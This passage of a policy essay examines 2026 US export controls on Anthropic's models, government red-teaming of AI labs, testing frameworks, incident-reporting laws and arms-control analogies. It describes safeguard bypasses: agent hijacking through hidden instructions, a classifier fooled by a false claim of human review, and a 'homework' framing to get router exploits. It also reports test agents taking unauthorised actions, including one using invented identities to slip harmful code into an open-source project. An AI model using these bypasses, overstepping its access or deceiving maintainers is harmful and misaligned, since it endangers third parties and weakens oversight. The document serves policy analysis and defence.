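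BIS could have issued a narrower order that required a licence only for requests on certain subjects, or only for customers it named. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in the temporary 0Y521 series once it knows which technical features worry it, so that every developer could see the threshold. Publishing a control would take longer than sending a letter, but the control would also apply to OpenAI and Google.

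Companies supplied the information that led to the order, as they usually do in export control. Amazon had important information and reported it, first to Anthropic, as it should have. It also has its own interests as an investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider. The five other callers are anonymous. A regulator can use tips like these if it lets the accused company see the evidence and answer it. Here the joint review came after the order, and it seems to have settled in about two weeks what the two sides had failed to settle in a day of phone calls.

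Nobody has a good estimate of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, and quotes a Deutsche Bank analyst who thought a lasting restriction would be bad news for American technology firms. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the order signaled to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI. Foreign governments and banks seem likely to draw that lesson, but an outage of under three weeks is too short to show whether many did. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions the continuing risk that the government could turn the models off again, which investors would have to take into account. The clearest account of a particular loss came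 from a small customer.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, had built Fable into its development work, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. It said the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because rivals would gain ground that it could never recover (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It is hard to see how losing a model that had been on sale for three days could threaten the company's existence, but its developers had clearly lost a tool they were paying for.

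Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing mainly that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under ECRA and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). ECRA shields most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions, so a challenger does best by arguing that the agency had no power to act. Several lawyers with no stake in the case thought this was a serious argument. Legion also invoked the protection for "informational materials" in sanctions law.

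No court ruled on the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Lutnick withdrew the order. Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption had ended in much the same way. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). She was speaking as an advocate, but the government's power to do this again is as uncertain as it was in June.

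By early December, no second letter against a deployed model had become public. There may still have been one, since BIS does not publish these letters and the wording of Anthropic's became known only because reporters obtained it. In November 2026, BIS extended its control over remote access through a published regulation that applied to chips.

Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, had said he was suing because the government could do the same to another company, "like OpenAI". That same week, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

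## Testing, reporting and access: continuous interaction with AI developers

Lutnick's letter interrupted work that government testers had been doing with Anthropic and OpenAI for nearly two years. The testers got early access to the companies' models, looked for ways around the safeguards and told the companies what they found.

In the full cycle, a developer lets government testers use a model before release. The testers report weaknesses, the developer fixes them, and the testers try again. The developer then releases the model in stages, often to a few trusted customers first, and monitors how people use it. If something goes wrong, the developer reports the incident and revises the safeguards, and the testers start on the new version.

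### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf, for example to fill in forms on websites. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. Its staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

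OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, while BIS took a year to revise its 2022 chip rule. OpenAI had the easier task, though, because it only had to change its own product.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests advanced models, worked with OpenAI over a longer period. From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked the OpenAI safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The two met about once a week. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforces its rules and retrained its classifiers.

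OpenAI gave AISI access that no criminal would have, including unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal bypass, and it set off so many warnings that an outsider would probably have been banned before finding one. Deep access helps testers find weak points quickly but makes it harder to judge how often a real attacker would succeed.

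Anthropic worked with both institutes in much the same way. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the exchange. The company fixed that flaw. Another bypass disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts and had reason to make the work look successful. UK AISI recommended both on its website, so it presumably doesn't dispute them. But neither account describes any finding the company declined to fix.

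In spring 2026, GAO, Congress's audit agency, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without the developers' cooperation. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours. They obtained information useful for a bombing or an attack on the power grid and judged the resulting plans largely viable, although they also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests included too few trials to compare the chatbots. Covert tests like these are probably more useful to Congress than to engineers, who need to know which safeguard failed and why.

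### What each side knows

A developer can examine how people use its model but mostly doesn't know which questions would worry a weapons designer. Officials who do know have secrets to protect and don't see the conversations. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, combined their knowledge to build a classifier to detect attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic used it on real conversations and planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, so that other developers could copy it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports good early results, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

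Governments also have threat intelligence and the power to compel, while developers have the engineers who can change a model and the computers to run it. In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government a "significant" share of computing power for testing and research, staff to work with government evaluators, and advance copies of the company's reports on misuse.

CAISI needs the help. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report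 informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians or companies influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more money and attention.

The centre has more companies' models to test. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and AI Law Wiki (2026) dates the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026. But outsiders see less of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI's July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still became public. CAISI didn't need the developer's permission for that assessment because anyone can download the model.

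FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a public test that the centre also helped the data company Scale AI develop. Answers to its 600 ambiguous chemistry questions could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered correctly about half the time, and the best was correct about 67 percent of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low. Scale kept the test questions private so that developers couldn't train on them.

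### The order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that tried to make some of this routine. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets deadlines for agencies and gives developers a choice. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a process for testing models and were required to consult the White House and the Commerce Department, whose standards institute houses CAISI.

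The process has several steps:

- The agencies write a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold.
- A developer may ask whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
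- The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The order creates no duty for developers. It also states that its section on releasing models does not authorise a mandatory licence or other official permission for new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and a later one gave the government 90 days.

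The White House met its own deadline for the framework but did not make it public. Officials announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and went through it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said there was no plan to publish it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret.

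Officials have a good reason to hide the test, since developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under a limit. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as how long a review takes or whether a company can contest a result. BIS publishes these rules for exporters. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' worry that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

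The NSA also leads in setting the threshold and then decides which models exceed it, two jobs that most systems separate. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision. Adding assessors would take time, and a 30-day review has little to spare, but someone outside the NSA could then catch a mistake.

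### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may find the same one. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late, and CISA opened its reporting software in August.

Suppose a security company uses an AI model to find a flaw in a database program that many hospitals run. It sends a report to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that a report that meets CISA's requirements leads to a case on VINCE, the platform the agency already used to coordinate disclosure. The maker of the database can then write a patch, and Gold Eagle is supposed to help get validated information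 to hospitals and other operators quickly. BIS's 2015 draft rule on intrusion software could have slowed this sort of exchange with licence applications.

Gold Eagle can't make the database company fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at its launch that officials hadn't said who would run it day to day or how they would protect the reports, which would be very valuable to a thief. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as its managers but lists liability and confidentiality as open questions for companies that take part. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had promised too much, though they expected the initiative to help somewhat in deciding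 which flaws to patch first. That would be useful, since few organisations can patch everything at once.

### Who gets the model first

A clearinghouse helps defenders more if they get a powerful model before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied this idea by giving Mythos to selected organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that the programme grew from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. OpenAI took the same approach with its limited release of GPT-5.6 later that month.

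Trusted-partner release is a private counterpart of export licensing. The developer checks who the customer is and what it wants to do, sets conditions, and can withdraw access. It is better able to enforce its conditions than BIS, because it runs the model and can see the customer's requests to it, while BIS checks few exports after they leave. But a company whose licence application BIS intends to deny gets written reasons and can appeal, while an organisation that asks for Mythos and doesn't get it has no such rights.

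Anthropic chose its first partners itself and consulted officials as the list grew. The government became more involved after the June order against the company. Anthropic described the organisations that got Mythos back as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Lutnick named these organisations. Ruwitch and Simon's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in the same week to let the administration screen the users of its new model.

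Officials should probably have some say in choosing partners. They may know that a customer has links to a foreign intelligence service, and a developer left to itself might favour its biggest clients. But the executive order has no criteria for the choice, and the framework that might contain some is secret. Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over labelling the company a "supply chain risk".

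The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. Publishing them would give an attacker little help and would let a rural hospital find out whether it was worth applying.

### Rating a bypass

Developers and officials also need to agree on how serious a problem is, and in June they had no common way to describe one. On the day Lutnick withdrew his order, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards, which it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

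| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The bypass makes even experts much faster |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

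Suppose a student discovers that Fable will write a working attack on one brand of home router if she calls it homework, and she posts the wording on a forum. The capability gain is low because weaker models can write the same attack, and the breadth is low because the trick works only for that router. The other two scores are high because the trick works on the first try and anyone can read the post. The draft has no numbers, but on a scale of 1 to 5 the trick would score 1, 1, 5 and 5, a total of 12 out of 20.

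If a team of experts needs weeks of prompting to unlock everything Mythos can do, and tells nobody how, the scores are 5, 5, 1 and 1, which also add up to 12. An official should worry much more about the experts' bypass, since a foreign intelligence service has experts and can wait weeks. The framework will work better if people report the four scores separately or give capability gain more weight. They should also update the scores, because a bypass that only one team knows about can be on a forum the next day.

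The draft would have helped in June, when the dispute was largely about capability gain. Amazon's bypass ranked near the bottom on that criterion in Anthropic's tests. But someone has to assign the scores, and a developer with a product to sell will tend to assign low ones. Exporters have the same incentive when they classify their own goods, but they can ask BIS for a ruling. CAISI could issue similar rulings for AI developers.

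Anthropic promised more details soon, round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses, and immediate countermeasures in the worst cases. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses of Fable. The framework doesn't seem to have become a common standard since, and the milestones that the White House and six companies agreed to on 3 December don't mention one.

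### What keeps a voluntary promise

Those milestones are part of an accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, in which the companies promised to police themselves and each other. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that many of them made similar pledges to President Biden in 2023, and that the protections they then built didn't stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. The new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development process and raise the alarm.

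CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal teams, hire external auditors to monitor model safety, and announce how they will keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance. The dates make broken promises easier to notice, but the White House has not announced a penalty for them.

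Britain has already seen that voluntary access can lapse. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested AI agents' hacking skills with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. AISI said its setup did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic blamed both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber tests.

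Weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times broke the story, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) discusses it alongside AISI's findings. The British government says Anthropic and AISI still work closely together. Anthropic may have had a decent reason, such as its pause on outside tests or that only selected American organisations could use the model. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. A developer doesn't have to give a reason when access is voluntary, and AISI had no legal means to insist on testing.

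In practice, the American government can put pressure on developers to take part in its "voluntary" review. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), the review is backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and the timing fits. OpenAI staggered its release two weeks after Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic promised wider access on the day he withdrew the order. The same analysis notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which would let it comply with another such order without cutting off all users.

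Still, the threat explains only part of this cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to testers in 2024, long before anyone in government had treated a chatbot as an export. Good testing makes their products safer, and a government's approval reassures customers. OpenAI has asked for mandatory pre-release tests by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the motives are a mixture of real concern and self-interest, because large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

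The threat may also discourage reporting. Amazon told Anthropic and then the White House about the bypass it had found, and about a day later two models were unavailable worldwide. The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell officials, and a developer with a worrying test result has even more reason to keep quiet.

### Reporting duties

Laws can prevent some of this by making reports compulsory, so that nobody has to decide whether being candid is worth the risk. Since October, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force has been telling AI labs to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". But the binding reporting duties in the US are in state law, which the administration has been trying to override. Lathrop GPM's *New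 Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links the June order to one from December 2025 on federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
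| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly target companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must also publish a safety framework, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. New York has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

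California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety testing. These break-ins apparently injured nobody, so the companies could probably have argued that they had nothing to report. A law meant to give early warning ought to cover such cases, because they reveal problems that are still easy to fix.

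The European code covers more. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. They also agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks before they release a model, and usually to bring in outside evaluators.

The EU also consulted more widely on the code than most governments do on an export rule. The AI Act, a binding law, sets general duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code explains one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. They published three drafts for comment before the final text in July 2025, about two months late. Corporate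 Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that AI companies got their own workshops with the experts, while other participants had fewer chances to speak.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code went well beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still satisfy the European Commission that they meet their duties under the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they don't.

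## Whether states could govern dual-use AI without industry

Meta could refuse to sign the European code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Governments can fine companies, search their offices and shut them down, and for decades states have made agreements with one another to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Perhaps they could also govern AI without the companies' cooperation, by writing the rules, sending in inspectors and punishing violators.

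### The case for states alone

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a full version of this idea, borrowed from nuclear governance. A company would have to tell its government before starting a very large training run, and might eventually need its approval. It would also have to describe its security, report on its data centres and pass safety tests before releasing a model. An international agency would check that each country's regulator was doing its job, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Countries that failed the check couldn't import the most advanced AI chips.

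This threat is credible because so few companies make the chips. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A regulator would have to watch perhaps five to ten AI developers, whose largest data centres are hard to hide.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building some of the enforcement into chips. Chips could be limited to a set amount of computing, or stop working without a current licence, while a global registry tracked who owned them. The aim is to let governments stop a dangerous training run anywhere in the world before it produces a model.

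Companies are also easier to bind than states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that states are notorious for breaking treaties, while even governments that lag behind in technology can fine Google billions of dollars. Private companies do most frontier AI work today, so governing AI may be easier than governing nuclear weapons was. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager add that this advantage may not last, because states that notice how far ahead the companies are may try to catch up.

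A government that writes its rules alone also gives companies less time to lobby against them and foreign buyers less time to stockpile.

The plan's weak point is the computing threshold. Belfield assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models, and accepts that the plan makes much less sense if developers learn to do more with less. DeepSeek's V3 suggested that they were doing so. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to become outdated, and suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computing than before. To do that, a regulator has to measure the abilities of the newest models, which belong to companies.

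### What inspectors achieved

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements and how each handled members that cheated.

| Agreement | How members check on each other | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (IAEA, since 1957) | Inspectors visit sites and report to a board, which can go to the UN Security Council | Iran ran a secret programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
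| Strategic arms (START treaties between Washington and Moscow) | On-site inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended the latest treaty in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) | Routine inspections, and inspections on demand at short notice | Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (since 1975) | Annual reports, with no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people |
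| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | Exchanges of information, with no inspections | Russia has blocked updates to the control lists |

Inspection helps, but inspectors seem to be better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the West learned the true extent of the Soviet programme, which lasted from 1973 to 1991, only when two of its scientists defected. The IAEA did have inspectors in Iran, but outsiders still exposed the secret nuclear programme there, and the inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. AI inspectors would presumably need informants too, and most people who could notice a secret training run work for AI companies or their suppliers.

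Enforcement was weaker than inspection. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical weapons treaty, can report violations to the Security Council but can't punish them, and Russia used its veto on the Council to protect Syria. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors, and the IAEA reported that it was complying. The United States still left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. Industry's participation wouldn't have saved that agreement.

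Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that non-proliferation is the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology with a strong precedent. Under it, the countries that have the technology keep it from spreading and accept some norms about its use. They found no clear case in which major powers gave up a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. Armies that renounced chemical weapons had other weapons to use instead.

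They also say that great powers haven't accepted inspections as invasive as the IAEA's. This is a little too strong, because under the first START treaty American and Russian inspectors kept a round-the-clock watch at certain missile facilities in each other's countries. But counting missiles doesn't make them less effective, whereas a hacking tool loses most of its value once the other side has seen it, so states will probably be less willing to open their AI programmes to inspection.

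Nuclear inspectors can also weigh the material they monitor. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can compare a plant's records with its stock. Governments built the first bombs themselves, so their own scientists could tell inspectors what to look for. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way. But a model is a file, and to learn whether it could help someone attack a power grid, an inspector has to run it and know how to draw out that ability. On this evidence, states could probably govern chips with little help from AI developers, but would struggle to do the same with models.

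### How Wassenaar stalls

Export control has its own problem, disagreement among states. Wassenaar's 42 members decide everything by consensus, including who may join, and have no procedure for expelling a member. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* traces the group to the early 1990s, when governments wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia became a founding member and has blocked new controls since its invasion of Ukraine. It has also kept out Montenegro, whose government says it meets all the conditions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

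In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia from the Wassenaar export control regime or carry on without it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Expelling Russia would need Russia's own vote, so governments have instead separately adopted the controls that were blocked in the regime.

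The EU did this in two rounds. In May 2025 its members confirmed that they had accepted controls outside the consensus, and that autumn the European Commission added them as a new series of EU-only entries, which cover quantum computers and chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes the move as a way around Moscow's veto. The members accepted more commitments in April 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the resulting update took effect on 20 November and added data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92.

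Smaller groups of states can act sooner, but their control lists diverge. For example, a data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,000 and 1,000 square millimetres of silicon has a performance density of 5. The American list includes every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so it covers this one, but the European list does not. CoCom and Wassenaar were supposed to close gaps like this.

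The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions. Its members updated the control lists at their December 2025 meeting, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), and The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the latest EU list includes those changes. SIPRI calls such updates incremental. Members can still agree on controls for items such as ceramics, but have trouble agreeing on the technologies that matter most to AI.

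China and Israel have never joined. Israel copies much of the list anyway, but China has its own export controls and no obligation to follow anyone else's.

None of this shows that states need industry, because the deadlock is a dispute between governments that engineers could not settle. Consensus also does not guarantee a good rule, since all the members agreed to the flawed 2013 entry on intrusion software.

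### The chemical weapons compromise

The Chemical Weapons Convention falls between a regime run by states alone and one in which states interact continuously with industry. Only states can join, and 193 have, but private companies own most of the plants that could make the ingredients of chemical weapons. One such ingredient, thiodiglycol, is a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink and is one chemical step from mustard gas.

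Verifying a ban on chemical weapons required inspecting chemical plants, so diplomats needed to know how plants work. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group, advised US negotiators during the 1980s. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where officials and chemical companies from more than 60 countries discussed a treaty. Companies also opened plants for trial inspections during the talks. These trials helped answer questions that few diplomats could have answered alone, such as which records a plant keeps and how an inspector can check a reactor without learning the recipe.

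A company that makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink has to declare this through its government, because it makes more than one tonne. The OPCW may also inspect the plant, because it makes more than ten. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors have up to four days to check that the plant's output matches its declaration and that it isn't making anything more dangerous. The company can protect trade secrets, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection.

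Under the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a suitable type and amount. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal on the day somebody invents it, even if it isn't on the treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules mainly determine what companies must declare and which plants get inspected. The broad ban mattered because members didn't change the schedules until 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, when they added the Novichok agents that had poisoned people in England.

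Chemical companies had good reasons to cooperate on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Western suppliers had embarrassed the industry by selling Iraq ingredients for chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. American producers warned that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

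The Chemical Weapons Convention has had mixed results, though better than most arms control treaties. Its members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection on 12 hours' notice, but none did in the treaty's first 27 years. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop such an inspection. To protect American companies, Congress forbade inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. If other countries copy this rule, cheating will be easier to hide.

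Industry can also help defeat a treaty. From 1991, experts worked on ways to verify the ban on biological weapons, but in 2001 the United States rejected the resulting proposal. An American ambassador said it would still let violators hide their work at undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues also cite concern about proprietary information as a reason, and American drug companies had opposed routine visits to their laboratories. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

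Chemical companies such as the ink maker could support a ban on mustard gas because they didn't want to sell it and lost nothing when the law banned it. AI companies do sell the dangerous ability, because they make money from models with general skills, and a model that can find a software flaw for a bank to fix can also find one for a thief to exploit. Their advice on how to inspect a model is therefore more trustworthy than their advice on which models need inspecting.

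### Why governments might keep needing the companies

The argument for continuous interaction between governments and companies has four premises: companies hold knowledge that governments lack, capabilities change faster than control lists, harm depends on uses that the provider can see, and companies operate the controls anyway.

The natural objection to the premise about knowledge is that governments can test models themselves. GAO bypassed four chatbots' safeguards without help, and CAISI assessed a Chinese model by downloading it. Governments also know more than companies about warheads and pathogens. With a proper budget, they could hire enough engineers to need no outside help.

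Independent testing of AI models would be worth doing, and it would answer much of the argument that states need industry. But outsiders can test a closed model only after its release, unless the developer gives them earlier access. They can find that a safeguard fails, but usually not why, and they can't repair it. A law could compel access, but companies under compulsion tend to answer only the questions that officials think to ask. The argument is therefore strong for testing before release and for fixing the problems found. It is weaker for judging how dangerous a model is, where independent testers should make the final judgment.

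Control lists are slow to update. Nearly a year passed between Wassenaar's decisions of December 2025 and the EU list that put them into force, and in that time Anthropic released at least three versions of Mythos. But a government with broad enough powers can act without a list, by using catch-all controls and is-informed letters or by writing a ban based on purpose, as the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

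Broad powers remove the legal obstacles to acting quickly, but officials still have to know where to use them. A purpose-based ban works for nerve gas because hardly anyone has a peaceful reason to hold a large stock of it, whereas nearly everyone has a peaceful reason to use a chatbot. Lutnick could act as fast as he wanted in June, but his letter cut off hospitals as well as spies. Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI provided the information that led to a narrower remedy by working through the evidence together. So the premise is true, but it supports using regular contact with industry to guide broad powers, not to replace them.

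The premise about use is hardest to defend for open-weight models. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider sees what they ask. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones, so anyone who intends harm can avoid monitoring by waiting for an open model to catch up.

Open models can be partly controlled after release, because many people use them through hosting companies that can check their customers, and chip controls hinder large-scale use. A small group of users remains out of sight, and neither continuous interaction between states and industry nor a state acting alone can change that. The last useful time to act is before the developer publishes the weights, when it can still test the model and decide to hold something back. Early contact with developers of open models therefore matters more, and the most important of these developers are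 in China.

Relying on what providers see also poses a problem for civil liberties. A chatbot company knows a great deal about its users' health, politics and work, and a government that receives "usage data" could learn it too. Providers should probably report incidents and patterns of abuse, but not ordinary conversations.

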